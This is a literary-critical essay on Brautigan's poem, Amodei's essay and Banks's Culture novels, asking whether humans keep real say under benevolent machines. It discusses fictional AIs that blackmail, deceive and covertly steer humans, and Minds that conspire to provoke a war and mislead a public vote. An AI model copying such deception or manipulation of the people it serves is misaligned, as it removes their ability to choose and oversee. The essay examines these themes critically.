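Nobody in the poem decides to let the machines take charge, refuses their care or asks why they act as they do. Brautigan doesn't give the machines a purpose. By contrast, the humanoids have their directive and Colossus was supposed to prevent war, so readers can see how each instruction led to its results. "Loving grace" describes how Brautigan's machines feel or behave towards others, but not what they are trying to achieve. Two loving parents might raise their children very differently if one aimed above all to keep the child safe and the other to bring up an independent adult.

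The forest in the poem has deer but no wolves. A machine that watched over all mammals would have to decide whether to let wolves eat deer. It could protect the deer and starve the wolves, feed the wolves some other way, or leave both alone. Somebody might reasonably oppose any of these policies. The harmony in the poem depends on such conflicts not arising, or on the machines having already settled them.

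The word "grace" makes it even harder to object. In Christian teaching, grace is favour that God gives to people who have not earned it and cannot claim it as a right. Colossus offers a brutal bargain, peace in exchange for obedience, while Brautigan's machines ask for nothing. That is kinder, but people who give nothing in return have little to withhold if they come to dislike the arrangement.

Brautigan was expressing a wish in a three-stanza poem, so he didn't need to describe a system of government or explain who would enforce the peace. These omissions matter more when readers treat the poem as a plan.

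### Does Brautigan mean it?

Hayward, who printed the poem, took it at face value. He said that it caught him with its "magical references to benign machines keeping order" and suited his circle's optimism about computers. Brautigan never says that the machines keep order, though that is a natural inference. The critic Steven Moore, in "Paper Flowers" (2009), doesn't settle how far Brautigan believed in the machines, but he hears the excitement of the period in the collection, a "giddy sense of new possibilities". Vijay Nambisan also thought the poem innocent. In a 2000 review for *The Hindu*, reprinted by American Dust, he argued that neither computers nor humans try to dominate in it, and that no one could write such a poem any more because people now assume that being in a computer's care means being in its power. Griffin (2025), in *An annotated reading of "All Watched Over by Machines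 of Loving Grace"*, connects the poem with the optimism about technology before the moon landing.

Other readers find the poem ironic. Carlos Seligo of Stanford wrote in 2011 that its irony is as subtle and complex as Brautigan's mixed metaphors, which he thought always do at least three things at once. Jen (2012), in *All Watched Over By Machines Of Loving Grace?*, a post for the same graduate seminar, was reminded of *The Matrix*, the 1999 film in which machines farm human beings. She points out that the people in the film are free of their labours, and that the users of the machines have become the tools. Robert Gangewere, who included the poem in a 1972 anthology about the American environment, did not decide whether it was ironic. He observed that American poets seldom show technology and nature in harmony, and that if the poem is ironic, it is like most other poems about machines in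 opposing them.

The sincere reading best explains the first two stanzas. English 738T searched the text for evidence of a dark meaning and found none, only words such as "harmony" and "peacefully" and a speaker who keeps begging for more. The imagery of water and sky also gives little sign of mockery.

An ironic reading better explains "it has to be!", since the speaker sounds like someone talking himself into something. It also helps explain "pines and electronics", which puts two things that don't belong together in one list as if the pairing were ordinary. The ironic reading depends mostly on the final line. Schlock Value's blog post *All Watched Over By Machines of Loving Grace* (2021) traces its author's suspicion to that line, which he read with a sneer. He then wondered whether this was fair, because the rest of the poem is about cooperation, and admitted that he wanted the world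 it describes. Even the writer at English 738T felt a shiver at "loving grace", but attributed it to living in an age of surveillance.

In another poem in the booklet, about the nerves of early love, Brautigan writes that rain is falling somewhere, "programming flowers and keeping snails happy". Programming is gentle there, which suggests that he could use the word in "mutually programming harmony" without menace. In a third poem, the speaker imagines being a catfish at the bottom of a pond and loving a lonely person on the bank, who suddenly feels at peace and never learns why. The catfish's love is very close to loving grace, and nothing in the poem hints that it is sinister.

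But Brautigan could also make tenderness unsettling. In a third poem, a man treats a woman much as a humanoid might have treated Aurora. He remakes her bedroom, takes away all her things, puts her in a bed with white satin covers, and stands in the doorway watching her sleep with her face turned away from him.

Brautigan probably meant the wish. He published the poem through people who read it as hopeful, and let the Diggers reprint it the following year in a free pamphlet. He may also have known he was exaggerating, and Steven E. Jones, in *Against Technology* (2006), calls the poem's religious language both ironic and deliberately naive. The readers who think of *The Matrix* are mostly commenting on what it would be like to live under such machines, and they could be right even if Brautigan was sincere.

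### Curtis's attack on the idea

In the 1970s a group of hippie programmers took the name Loving Grace Cybernetics from the poem's title and ran Community Memory, a public computer bulletin board, from a terminal in a Berkeley record shop. They left out the words "watched over", which suited a system that people used to leave messages for one another.

Adam Curtis used the poem's full title sarcastically for a 2011 BBC documentary series. He argues that computers have not freed people, and that people have come to see themselves and nature as parts of self-regulating systems, which has made them worse at noticing who has power. In the second of the three films, which includes Brautigan reading the poem, Curtis traces the belief that nature returns to balance by itself, which ecologists and cyberneticians had helped to spread. He reports that later ecologists found constant and unpredictable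 change instead. Curtis also describes American communes that tried to live as systems without leaders. He says forceful members came to dominate the others, and those who suffered couldn't organise against them because the communes had ruled out politics.

Curtis's example exposes a difficulty in the poem, although a few failed communes don't prove that every leaderless group will fail, and he tends to move quickly from an idea to its supposed consequences. "Mutually programming harmony" suggests that nobody needs to be in charge, but "watched over" suggests that somebody is. If the machines only watch, however lovingly, they don't protect a bully's victims. To stop him, they have to decide what counts as bullying and enforce that decision, which means they govern.

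### Amodei's "Machines of Loving Grace"

In October 2024 Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, borrowed the end of the poem's title for an essay on what could go right with AI. "Machines of Loving Grace" is much more practical than the poem and mostly concerns disease, mental health, poverty and government. Amodei warns against treating technological goals in religious terms, though the word "grace" in his title has religious connotations. He ends by citing Banks's *The Player of Games* to support the view that fairness and cooperation tend to win.

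Amodei asks what would give people's lives meaning if AI did everything. He thinks a task doesn't become meaningless just because an AI could do it better. He points out that most people are not the best in the world at anything and don't seem much troubled by it. He enjoys getting better at a video game or cycling faster up a mountain even though others are far better at both. In his view, meaning comes mostly from relationships rather than paid work, and people could still spend years on a difficult project.

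This is a good reply to Gay, who gave up the violin because the humanoids would always play better. It works less well for someone who wants to be needed. A doctor who cares more about curing patients than about practising medicine skilfully can't get satisfaction from treating people whom a machine would have treated better.

Amodei is less sure how people would support themselves. He expects that today's economic arrangements will eventually stop making sense, and considers a universal basic income as one part of an answer. He also speculates about an economy in which AI systems give people resources according to what the systems judge worth rewarding, with that judgment ultimately derived from human values. In such an economy, machines could steer people by deciding which ways of life to reward.

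Unlike Brautigan, Amodei considers people who don't want the machines' help. He worries that those who reject AI might fall further behind, and compares them to opponents of vaccines. But he says it would be wrong to coerce them, and suggests improving their understanding of science, perhaps with AI's help. He would let people refuse, which the humanoids never do, though he plainly hopes few will. He doesn't say how anyone who refused would make a living.

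Amodei does not think a good outcome is inevitable. He sees no strong reason to expect AI to favour democracy by its nature, and says that people who want it to do so will have to fight for that. Brautigan's speaker wanted the machines "the sooner the better", but in "We Must Pace the Frontier" (September 2026), Amodei argued for outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation.

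## Banks's Culture: how citizens live and decide under the Minds

The Scottish novelist Iain M. Banks described in detail who keeps the peace in the Culture, his imaginary society of about thirty trillion people, and what happens to anyone who dislikes living there. Brautigan left both questions open for his cybernetic meadow. Most of the action in Banks's Culture stories takes place outside the Culture, so the best guide to ordinary life there is his essay *A few notes on The Culture*, which a friend posted to an internet newsgroup for him in August 1994. In it, Banks warned readers that the Culture doesn't really exist, then described its history, economy and politics as if it did.

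The Culture's human citizens are born healthy and live for three and a half to four centuries. They can switch off pain, release drugs from glands in their heads, and change sex at will over about a year. Most live on Orbitals, artificial rings about ten million kilometres around, each of which can eventually hold about fifty billion people. An AI, often a Mind, runs each Orbital's transport, factories and communications from the Hub at the ring's centre. Every starship also has a Mind, which controls the ship much as a brain controls a body.

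The Culture has no money and hardly any property. Damnjanović (2023), in *Fully Automated Luxury Gay Space Communism*, quotes a scene from Banks's novella *The State of the Art* in which Li, who is visiting Earth with a Culture ship in 1977, insists on being paid. The ship makes him a flawless diamond the size of his fist. He loses interest in it and leaves it lying around. The narrator stubs her toe on it at least twice, and the ship finally leaves it in orbit around Neptune.

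Machines too simple to be conscious do the drudgery, and people work only as a hobby. In *Use of Weapons* (1990), a newcomer meets a man who cleans tables. He specializes in alien religions in which temples, graves or prayers have to face a certain way, but he never finishes because new examples and theories keep appearing. "When you clean a table you clean a table," he explains. He can finish that job, although a machine could do it and nobody depends on him.

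Other AIs design the Minds within broad limits, so that they want to live, to experience and understand things, and to enjoy their own thinking. No founder gave the Minds an order like the humanoids' Prime Directive, so people in the Culture can't be trapped by one badly worded command, as the people of Two Rivers were. But citizens also have no written promise to hold the Minds to, and depend on the Minds continuing to wish them well.

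### Ballots and the vote on a war

Any citizen can propose a ballot on any issue at any time, and everyone, human or machine, has one vote. If the question concerns only part of a habitat, the people and machines who can reasonably claim to be affected may vote. Citizens argue about it beforehand on the public information network, where Banks thinks an individual has the most influence. A Hub or another machine then usually carries out the result. Humans mostly take turns helping, more as "liaison officers" than as executives. The Culture also tries to keep power away from anyone who wants it badly.

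These arrangements partly answer Hayek's objection that a planner has to impose one set of aims on people who disagree. Abundance removes many disagreements, since a person who wants a house in the mountains doesn't have to take anything from a person who wants a boat. People can vote on what they have to share, such as how many aircraft to allow overhead. A group that loses a vote it cares about can sometimes break away.

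The largest group to leave the Culture did so over its war with the Idirans, a warlike religious species. Before the war, the Culture's ships and habitats voted separately on whether to fight. The minority declared itself neutral and became known as the Peace faction. Many of its members never rejoined after the war because the Culture would not renounce the future use of force. By Banks's count, millions of ships, hundreds of Orbitals and whole star systems were still outside the Culture.

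The Culture let a whole region drop out of a war, which few governments would do, and this is strong evidence that its people can direct their own society. Banks's theory is that living in space makes rebels hard to control. A ruler can surround a rebellious town on a planet, but a ship that supplies its own needs can fly away, and a ruler who destroys it loses whatever he wanted from it. The Culture itself began this way about nine thousand years earlier, as an alliance of ships and habitats that left to become independent of states and companies.

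A pacifist whose Orbital voted for war would have had to move away. Moving is easier in the Culture than almost anywhere else, since up to a tenth of its citizens may be travelling in peacetime.

People also influence the Culture without voting. Banks suggests that if it treats one sex better than the other, more people will change to that sex, until the imbalance creates pressure for reform. He adds that if most people spend their time drugged, something must be wrong with reality, and "one would hope" that society would improve it. This is the kind of feedback Wiener studied, and it depends on people controlling their own bodies. Ruth's contentment in *The Humanoids* provided no such feedback, because the humanoids had drugged her.

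### Manners, slap-drones and private thoughts

The Culture has no laws, and people enforce manners instead. If someone behaves badly, others may stop speaking to him or inviting him to parties, and may post sarcastic anonymous stories about him on the network. These penalties hurt because people in the Culture need one another for company and for very little else. There is also little to steal, since anyone can have a copy of almost anything.

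Manners are less oppressive than police, but they offer little protection against unfairness. A court has to tell the accused what he is charged with and let him answer. Where only manners govern behavior, a person with odd but harmless tastes may be treated as coldly as a cruel one, and he has nowhere to appeal.

Manners can also work like orders. In a scene from *Use of Weapons* that Damnjanović quotes, the Culture agent Diziet Sma mentions her orders and is told that she has only "agreed-on courses of action". She nods and repeats the phrase. Ships face the same pressure. In *Excession* (1996), one is very forcefully advised not to investigate a mysterious object any further. It is free to ignore the advice, but it complies.

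A snub isn't enough for murder, so the Culture offers the murderer treatment and assigns him a slap-drone, a machine that follows him for the rest of his life to make sure he never kills again. Someone who kills at fifty might be followed for three centuries. The philosopher Joseph Heath, whom Damnjanović cites, argues that slap-drones reduce repeat offending to zero and that the prospect of one deters others. The drone protects other people from the murderer, so it isn't paternalist. The treatment is closer to paternalism, but Banks says that the Culture offers it, whereas Sledge could not refuse his operation. Banks doesn't say who decides that a person is guilty.

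The ban on reading minds protects citizens from the Minds. A Mind can look directly into a person's thoughts, but doing this without permission is one of the Culture's strongest taboos. In *Excession*, a ship called the *Grey Area* breaks this taboo to uncover and punish genocide on a less advanced planet. Other ships shun it and call it *Meatfucker* instead of its chosen name.

The taboo against reading minds helps protect citizens' self-direction. A citizen who argues against a Mind would be at an even greater disadvantage if it could read what she was about to say, or find out which argument would make her give in. But the only penalty for breaking the taboo is social disapproval, and the *Grey Area* keeps its power to read minds and goes on using it. Humans couldn't enforce the ban, and probably couldn't detect a discreet breach, so it depends on the Minds continuing to despise any Mind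 that breaks it.

### "Decisive participation" and "passengers, pets and parasites"

Elsewhere in the essay, Banks seems to expect citizens to do more than vote. He believed that a planned economy could be more productive and more moral than a market, but said that real planned economies had always lacked the "continual, intimate and decisive participation" of ordinary people. He wanted citizens to choose the goals, design the plans and help carry them out. Yet he also says that the Culture's starships don't need humans to run them, and that humans aboard have a status "somewhere between passengers, pets and parasites".

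The two statements don't strictly contradict each other, because the first is about planned economies that people might build one day, and Banks says the Culture has gone beyond even those. But he presents the Culture as the better society, so it is fair to ask how much of this participation survives there.

Machines carry out the plans and presumably design most of them, but people on an Orbital could still have the final say about goals without doing any of the work. Similarly, if the people of a town vote for a park and engineers design and build it, the townspeople still chose to have it.

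Because citizens depend on the Hub for information, it is harder to be sure that they have the final say. In a vote on whether to build a city on an empty coast, for example, they would need to know the effects on wildlife and weather, which the Hub can predict far better than they can. If the Hub preferred to keep the coast empty, it could influence the vote without lying, by describing the drawbacks at length. A human council has the same problem with its officials, but it can hire other experts and understand most of what they say. Citizens of the Culture can ask another Mind. This is a real check, since the ships that left over the war show that Minds disagree, but citizens still have to trust one Mind or the other.

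People might also be able to dismiss Hub, the Mind that runs Masaq' Orbital. Goodreads' *Look to Windward Quotes* includes a speech from the 2000 novel in which Hub promises to protect its people for as long as they need it or "until I'm no longer welcome". Hub doesn't explain how they would tell it that it was unwelcome, but a ballot would be the obvious way. It also calls Minds "close to gods", so people who dismissed it would presumably want another Mind to replace it.

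Participation is much weaker on the ships. Banks says that the nature of a starship limits what its inhabitants can usefully vote on. He writes that even the most arrogant ships "at least pretend to listen" when guests suggest a detour to watch a supernova or more parkland on board, but if a ship is only pretending, its guests have decided nothing. In *The Player of Games* (1988), a foreign official asks the Culture's champion, Gurgeh, whether he could have a fleet of warships, and Gurgeh answers that he could try telling a ship what to do but wouldn't get very far. This is a sizeable exception, because the largest ships hold millions of people. However, those people can move to another ship, which makes them like hotel guests, who have no vote on how the hotel is run but don't usually feel oppressed.

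"Decisive participation" therefore fits the Culture only partly. Citizens may well decide what their Orbitals are for, but they don't decide much on ships, and Banks's essay has no example of humans outvoting the Minds. Damnjanović also notes that *Excession* somewhat undermines the idea that the Culture decides everything by referendum. According to the University of Toronto, where Heath teaches, he reads *Consider Phlebas* (1987), the first Culture novel, as depicting a future where the basic problems of social organisation get "essentially technocratic solutions". On that reading, people can vote but have few large questions to decide.

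### Linter stays on Earth

*The State of the Art* (1989) is about whether a citizen can leave the Culture. Sma, the narrator, serves on the *Arbitrary*, a ship secretly studying Earth in 1977. Her colleague Linter decides to stay on Earth for good and live as an ordinary human, giving up his drug glands and other Culture improvements.

Leach (2018), in *Iain M. Banks*, describes Linter's argument with Sma. Linter thinks people on Earth are more natural "because they live the way they have to", whereas Culture people live as they want to and have mutilated themselves. Sma replies that by this reasoning an amoeba would be even more natural, because it is cruder. Leach supports her by pointing out that present-day humans are also a product of evolution, so there is no reason to treat them as the natural form and any later change as a corruption.

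Sma makes the stronger case, but Linter's freedom to leave the Culture shouldn't depend on winning the argument. If people needed good reasons to leave, whoever judged those reasons would be making the decision for them. The *Arbitrary* disagrees with Linter and seriously considers whether to let him stay on Earth, but it says that when it "couldn't reasonably decide he was mad", it did what he asked. It can think he is wrong and still consider him sane, whereas the humanoids took opposition to their rule as a sign that the objector was unfit to judge.

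The decision was still the ship's. If it had judged Linter mad, nobody on Earth could have helped him, and only the *Arbitrary* would have had machines able to take him home. Leach compares humans and AIs in the Culture to children and parents, and gives the example of terminals, small devices people use to ask a Hub or ship for almost anything. In *The Player of Games*, Gurgeh has heard true stories of people who fell off cliffs and were caught by a machine because their terminals relayed the scream in time. People can leave their terminals behind, but frightening stories in the Culture usually begin with someone doing so. Linter prefers not to use his, though the ship may feel responsible if anything happens to him as a result.

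Muggers in New York stab Linter, and he dies. He would probably have lived if he had kept his normal Culture body, which can recover from wounds that would kill anyone else. Williamson's humanoids would never have let a man take such a risk, and the Culture's willingness to allow it is good evidence that its respect for choice is genuine. Because Sma tells the story and thinks Linter is mistaken, the story supports his right to leave more than his decision to do so.

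### The conditions of leaving

Linter is unusually harmless. Banks also describes citizens who want to become emperors or gods on some backward planet. The Culture first tries to distract them with elaborate games. If one of them gets his own starship, Contact, which handles the Culture's relations with other societies, is free to follow him and stop him from hurting anyone.

People who move to another civilisation lose access to the Culture's technology. Contact supervises their arrival so that they don't start with too great an advantage over the inhabitants, and it may interfere later if it sees fit. AIs that don't fit in face a harder choice between cooperating in their own redesign, accepting a more limited role, and going into exile on similar terms.

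These rules are mostly reasonable because they protect people who never agreed to receive a visitor with superhuman powers. But they also mean that the Culture may never entirely stop watching someone who leaves. In the short story "A Gift from the Culture", the narrator has moved to another planet, partly because the Culture bored him and partly because he disliked what Contact did to other societies. Criminals then want him because they have a Culture gun that will fire only for someone from the Culture.

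Anyone in the Culture can survive elsewhere, whether among the Peace faction, on one of the old habitats that only half belong to the Culture, or in a foreign civilisation. Vashti's contemporaries in "The Machine Stops", by contrast, could not live on the surface and had mostly stopped wanting to. Nobody removes the wish to leave the Culture, though most people won't have it. A person who swaps the Culture's medicine for a normal life on Earth gives up about three hundred years of life. The Culture doesn't impose this loss as a punishment, but it must keep many people at home who would otherwise be curious about living somewhere else.

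### The composer and the mountain

In *Look to Windward*, Ziller, a composer of the Chelgrian species, lives on Masaq' Orbital. He talks to the Mind at the Orbital's Hub through its avatar, a silver-skinned body. In a passage quoted on Goodreads, he asks what the point is of writing a symphony if a Mind can write one just as well.

The avatar first says that Ziller would get the feeling of achievement. Ziller sets this aside and asks what the point would be for the listeners. The avatar answers that they would know one of their own species had written it. Ziller asks it to suppose that they weren't told, or didn't care. It replies that not telling them would be concealing information, and that it has never met a group of humans who didn't care. Ziller admits that he dislikes it when Minds make original art of the kind he makes.

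The avatar then compares him to a mountain climber. Some people spend days struggling to a summit, risking injury and even death, and find a party picnicking there who came by aircraft. Ziller says he would be "pretty damned annoyed". The avatar agrees that it is rather rude to land while people are climbing, and says good manners require the party to share the picnic and express awe at the climbers' achievement. But the climbers wanted the struggle, which the aircraft doesn't take away. They could have flown up too if they had only wanted the view.

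This is a good answer for anyone who mainly enjoys the activity, and it is close to Amodei's point about cycling up a mountain. But it works less well for composers than for climbers, because a composer also wants to give people something they would otherwise not have. If a Mind can supply any number of equally good symphonies, the audience needs the composer's less. The avatar's remark about listeners is a better reply to this worry. People value a letter from a friend more than an equally well-written one from a stranger, and an audience may similarly value a symphony because a mortal creature struggled to write it. That helps composers only as long as people know who wrote what, and on Masaq' they would have to rely on the Minds to tell them.

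Even the avatar seems unsure of its comparison, since it breaks off to ask Ziller how far it has to take the analogy. The plot supports the argument more than Ziller does, since he finishes his symphony and a vast audience comes to hear it.

The picnic also depends on the climbers being free to risk a fall. The humanoids would have forbidden the climb, as they forbade Frank's football. In *Consider Phlebas*, a Culture woman called Fal has a climbing accident and, as the interviewer in Roberts (2014) reminds Banks, lies in pain for a day.

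Banks's own view of art was a little less consoling than the avatar's. He told Roberts that people in the Culture make art because they enjoy it and find it fulfilling, not to prove how brilliant they are, because they know at the back of their minds that "almost any Mind could do it better". He presents this mostly as a relief from competition, but for some artists it would be a serious loss.

### Banks defends the Culture

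When an interviewer asked Banks whether he would like to live in the Culture, he answered "Good grief yes" and called it his "secular heaven". The New Atlantis quotes this answer and reports that the critic Alan Jacobs finds a dissonance between such statements and the novels, where some characters try to put unpredictability and drama back into their lives. Banks told Roberts that in *Consider Phlebas* he had tried hard to make the Culture look like the villain at first. But he also said "La Culture: c'est moi" and admitted that his writing probably endorsed its point of view too much.

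Banks argued that the Culture has no hidden victims. He told Roberts that you can't find someone it exploits, grab him by the collar and shout "Here's your downtrodden masses!" The machines that do the dirty work can't suffer or even be bored. This is a strong reply to anyone who suspects that the Culture's comfort depends on exploitation. But it doesn't address the main complaint about the Minds, which is that people aren't in charge, however well they are treated.

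Banks also told Roberts that technology in the Culture is absolutely at people's command, because nobody has to work for a living. By technology he meant the machines that can't think or feel. He counted the Minds among those who give the commands, so his answer doesn't show that humans control the Minds.

In Orbit Books' 2012 interview *Iain M. Banks on the 25th Anniversary of the Culture*, Banks was asked whether people could have a utopia without handing control to machines. He said he had wanted to forestall the objection that a human utopia isn't believable, since creatures like us seemed to him too violent and too hostile to strangers. He suspected that abolishing scarcity would not be enough. So humans create the Minds, and enough of these godlike beings stay around "to save us from ourselves". Banks compared humans to children who create the adults and behave better as a result.

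That defence is openly paternalist and resembles Colossus's reason for restraining humans. The Minds use far gentler methods, and their citizens can leave. But parents normally expect their children to grow up and take over, whereas Banks describes no point at which the humans would outgrow the Minds.

Banks then weakened his own argument by suggesting that the Culture's humans might be naturally nicer than we are. If so, they have less need to be saved from themselves. He was considering a story about a part of the Culture where people had computers but no Minds and ran everything themselves. It might have shown how much the Minds were needed, but he said he didn't yet know how it would go, and he died the following year.

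Banks told Orbit Books that people in the Culture still fail, embarrass themselves and have their hearts broken, even though the Minds run their society.

### The need to feel useful

According to the appendix on the war in *Consider Phlebas*, which Damnjanović quotes, the only desire the Culture could not satisfy from within was "the urge not to feel useless". In his essay, Banks writes that people hate to feel useless as well as exploited. The Culture can adjust how much supervision its factories need so that anyone who wants a job has one, but work kept back to give people something to do isn't quite the same as work that needs doing.

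Banks thought that enjoyment alone would leave the Culture's citizens slightly empty, and that they therefore need Contact's good works among poorer societies, which range from open help to covert operations. He says that these let people feel "vicariously useful". Contact is a small part of the Culture, and the average citizen rarely meets one of its ships. Most people are like someone who is proud that his country sends doctors abroad but has never treated a patient.

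In the interview with Roberts, Banks compared the Culture at its worst to a lady of the manor who takes bread and sweets to the villagers. He thought this was still better than nothing, and noted that the lady's family may have helped make the villagers poor, whereas the Culture tries to help in situations it did nothing to cause. Its citizens still rely on strangers being worse off than they are in order to feel useful. Banks told Orbit Books that the Culture expects to fade away once nearly every civilisation behaves as it does. There would then be hardly anyone left to help, and its citizens would have to find another way to feel useful.

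## Banks's Culture: how the Minds use people and steer other societies

In *The Player of Games*, Contact gives Jernau Gurgeh something useful to do but doesn't tell him what it is. Gurgeh is one of the best game-players in the Culture, but he is bored, and winning no longer excites him. In the opening scene, which The Bookseller printed as an extract, he joins a mock battle in a desert against small flying missiles. He shoots badly, a missile hits him, and he lies paralysed in his suit, wondering what he is doing there. Afterwards he tells a friend "this is for children" and refuses to take his gun back.

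Special Circumstances, Contact's covert section, asks Gurgeh whether he would go on a very long journey, but won't explain it properly unless he agrees. While he hesitates, he plays a public match against a gifted girl and sees a chance of a perfect win, which nobody in the Culture has ever achieved. Mawhrin-Skel, a drone (a small conscious robot), secretly helps him cheat. He wins, though not perfectly. The drone, which says Special Circumstances dismissed it for its unstable character, then threatens to expose him unless he accepts the mission and asks for its reinstatement in return. No court would punish him for cheating, but exposure would ruin his reputation as a player, so he gives in.

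### The game that runs an empire

The Empire of Azad, two years' travel away, chooses its rulers through a game also called Azad. Gualeni (2021), in *Fictional Games and Utopia*, describes its cards, dice and three-dimensional boards, which are at least twenty metres to a side and which the players walk on. Some of the pieces are living things that change during play, and the ship that trains Gurgeh encourages him to sleep holding them so that he understands them better. The winner of the main tournament becomes emperor, and others who do well get high office. The results also determine which economic theory and religious creeds the state follows.

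Anyone may enter in principle, but a third sex called the apices dominates the males and females, and the ruling class keeps the best teachers for itself. It also tries to lower the intelligence of everyone else through sterilisation, deportation and starvation in chosen areas.

Gurgeh learns the game on the voyage and keeps winning once he arrives. *The State at Play* (Horová 2022) recounts how officials try bribery, a sex tape and attempts on his life. When none of this works, they broadcast fake matches and persuade him to say in an interview that the game is too much for him. He plays the real final against the emperor, Nicosar, in front of a small audience on a planet where the fire season is about to begin. Facing defeat, Nicosar sets the board alight and orders his guards to kill everyone in the room. The fire destroys the place, and Nicosar and most of the empire's leaders die.

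Flere-Imsaho, the drone accompanying Gurgeh as his assistant, saves his life and then explains that it spoke to Nicosar on the night before the final. It told him that Gurgeh was playing for the Culture in earnest, and that the Culture would take over the empire if Nicosar lost. Horová reads the threat as meant to make the emperor break the rules and so discredit the game on which his authority rested. The threat worked, and the Culture did not invade. When Gurgeh later asks a ship what the Culture did about the empire, he learns that it "didn't even bother", because the empire collapsed by itself.

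### Which choices were Gurgeh's own?

Gurgeh chose to cheat. The drone tempted him, but he knew it was wrong and could have refused. He accepted the mission under a threat, however, so he chose it only in the way a person chooses to give a robber his wallet. He might have gone willingly if Special Circumstances had told him what Azad was like and what it hoped to do there, but nobody tried this.

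During the tournament, the drone Flere-Imsaho steers Gurgeh with true information. Gurgeh has agreed to a physical wager with a senior judge, in which the loser will be castrated without anaesthetic. Before the match is over, he walks through the capital and sees people attacked in the street for no reason. The drone also shows him secret television channels on which the ruling class watches the torture and murder of children and pregnant women. He goes back and defeats the judge without further qualms. His disgust is his own, but the drone had known about the broadcasts all along and chose to show them to him on the night when they would be most useful.

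Language affects his play too. Flere-Imsaho notices that Gurgeh plays more callously after months of speaking Eächic, the empire's language. Jacobs (2009) points out in *The Ambiguous Utopia of Iain M. Banks* that Gurgeh begins to arrange his pieces like the Culture, with no central authority, only after speaking Marain for a while. The Minds invented Marain to shape the thinking of its speakers. Banks told Roberts that it was supposed to be free of cultural bias but contained "encouragements to think clearly and rationally", and he conceded that this was not really neutral.

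Gurgeh still chose his own moves, and he could have lost to Nicosar or gone out much earlier. But he didn't choose the purpose of winning. He thought he was finding out who was the better player, when he was deciding whether an empire would survive.

Horová quotes the critic Dalene Labuschagne, who concludes from the novel that the Culture offers people only an illusion of autonomy. Gualeni disagrees. He argues that the Minds are gamblers who lack complete information and are often wrong, and that the Culture is a utopia because it leaves room for uncertainty and deviant behaviour. He is right that Gurgeh's success wasn't guaranteed, but the Minds could hide their plan from Gurgeh even without knowing whether it would work.

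Horová says the plan could have worked only if Gurgeh didn't know about it. This is plausible during the match, since Gurgeh might have played worse or given something away if he had known he was bringing down a government. That reason no longer applies once Nicosar is dead, and the drone then tells Gurgeh most of the truth but leaves out one thing, which readers learn on the last page.

### The blackmailer tells the story

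The narrator of *The Player of Games* opens the novel by promising, "I'll tell you about me later", and at the end signs off as Flere-Imsaho, also known as Mawhrin-Skel. The drone that blackmailed Gurgeh is therefore the same one that became his helpful companion, and he never finds out.

The natural inference is that Special Circumstances planned the blackmail and that the drone's dismissal was a cover story. The drone may instead have really been dismissed, blackmailed Gurgeh on its own initiative, and got its job back as it had demanded, in which case Special Circumstances only took advantage of the crime. Either way, Special Circumstances sent Gurgeh away for years with his blackmailer in disguise.

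The drone withholds all this from Gurgeh, although he could easily have understood it. It may want to spare his feelings, which was Susan Calvin's excuse for the Machines' secrecy, or simply to avoid his anger. Either way, he cannot complain to Contact or to his friends that the Culture blackmailed him, because he thinks a bitter outcast was responsible.

The narrator, a drone that has lied to Gurgeh for years, admits to inventing his thoughts where it didn't know them, but insists that the story is true and asks, "Would I lie to you?" It was present for most of the events, so readers can probably trust it about those. They have more reason to doubt the passages about how absorbing and fulfilling he found the game, because these make the drone's conduct look better.

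The empire's cruelty is a strong reason to end it, and the Culture did so with far fewer deaths than an invasion would probably have caused. Horová doubts whether the Azadians benefited, since the Culture left them to manage the collapse alone, and Banks doesn't describe their lives afterwards. The empire starved and sterilised its subjects, so its fall helps them unless something equally bad replaces it, but a sudden loss of government across many planets could go badly in many ways.

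### Horza's case against the Culture

Horza, the main character of *Consider Phlebas*, would not have been surprised by Gurgeh's treatment. He is a Changer, one of the last of a species that can take on other people's appearance, and he spies for the Idirans in their war with the Culture. He knows the Idirans are fanatics who conquer other species for their god, but he sides with them because they are at least living creatures who run their own affairs, whereas he thinks the Culture's people have let machines take over.

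Heath (2017) argues in *Why the Culture Wins* that Horza has an underlying complaint: he wants a way of life with some deeper meaning, and the Culture turns everything into a joke. The Culture's warships have names such as *What are the Civilian Applications?* When strangers enviously tell Horza how much fun people have in the Culture, he waits with scorn for them to mention the drug glands.

The Idiran soldiers Horza meets while hunting for a stranded Mind refuse to treat him as an ally and kill people he cares about. He dies after Perosteck Balveda, a Culture agent he has held prisoner, tries to save him. By the end of the war, his whole species is extinct. All this counts against the Idirans as defenders of living things, but it doesn't answer his point about who rules the Culture. In the epilogue, the Mind he was hunting has taken his name. This is a generous tribute from an enemy, but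 it also means that a machine makes the final comment on him.

Heath gives the war's casualties as 851.4 billion, with more than 91 million ships lost. The Culture's people lived on ships and Orbitals and could retreat almost indefinitely, so the Culture had not faced conquest in the ordinary sense. It fought largely because it could not justify its comfortable life to itself if it let the Idirans subjugate everyone else.

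According to an appendix, Balveda had herself put into storage until the Culture could prove statistically that the war was justified, meaning that more people would have died if it had let the Idirans expand. The Minds eventually woke her with the proof, and she killed herself some months later. Banks told Roberts that he had wanted the Culture from the beginning to be able to prove, not merely assert, that its interference generally did good. He doesn't say why the proof failed to console Balveda. It may have been correct, but it depended on a forecast of centuries of history that never happened, which no human could check.

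### A conspiracy among Minds

In *Excession*, Minds deceive one another. The Affront are a jovial, sadistic species who have altered their own females so that sex hurts them. A group of Minds has long wanted to stop this, but the Culture will not start a war over it. When a powerful, mysterious object appears in space, the conspirators use it as bait and arrange for the Affront to get hold of a store of old Culture warships. The plan is for the Affront to attack, giving the Culture an excuse to defeat and reform them.

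The plan would have made the Culture's most important vote fraudulent. When citizens voted on the Idiran war, they knew roughly what the Idirans were doing. This time they would have seen what looked like an unprovoked attack, and the Minds who had provoked it would have been among those advising them how to respond.

Other Minds find out. Two ships, the *Shoot Them Later* and the *Serious Callers Only*, become suspicious and compare notes. The *Sleeper Service*, a giant ship that has passed for a harmless eccentric for forty years, has secretly built an enormous war fleet, and its arrival ends the fighting almost immediately. Minds can therefore check other Minds that are just as clever and well armed, whereas no one could check Colossus once it had joined forces with Guardian.

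But this protection is rather haphazard. It depends on some Minds being suspicious by temperament and on one of them having hidden a fleet, which might have alarmed people if it had belonged to the conspirators. Humans contribute very little. The main human character, the diplomat Genar-Hofoen, travels to the *Sleeper Service* on what he takes to be a mission for Special Circumstances. The ship has asked for him mainly so that he will make peace with a former lover who has lived on board for decades. This is fairly affectionate paternalism, but once again a man makes a journey without knowing why.

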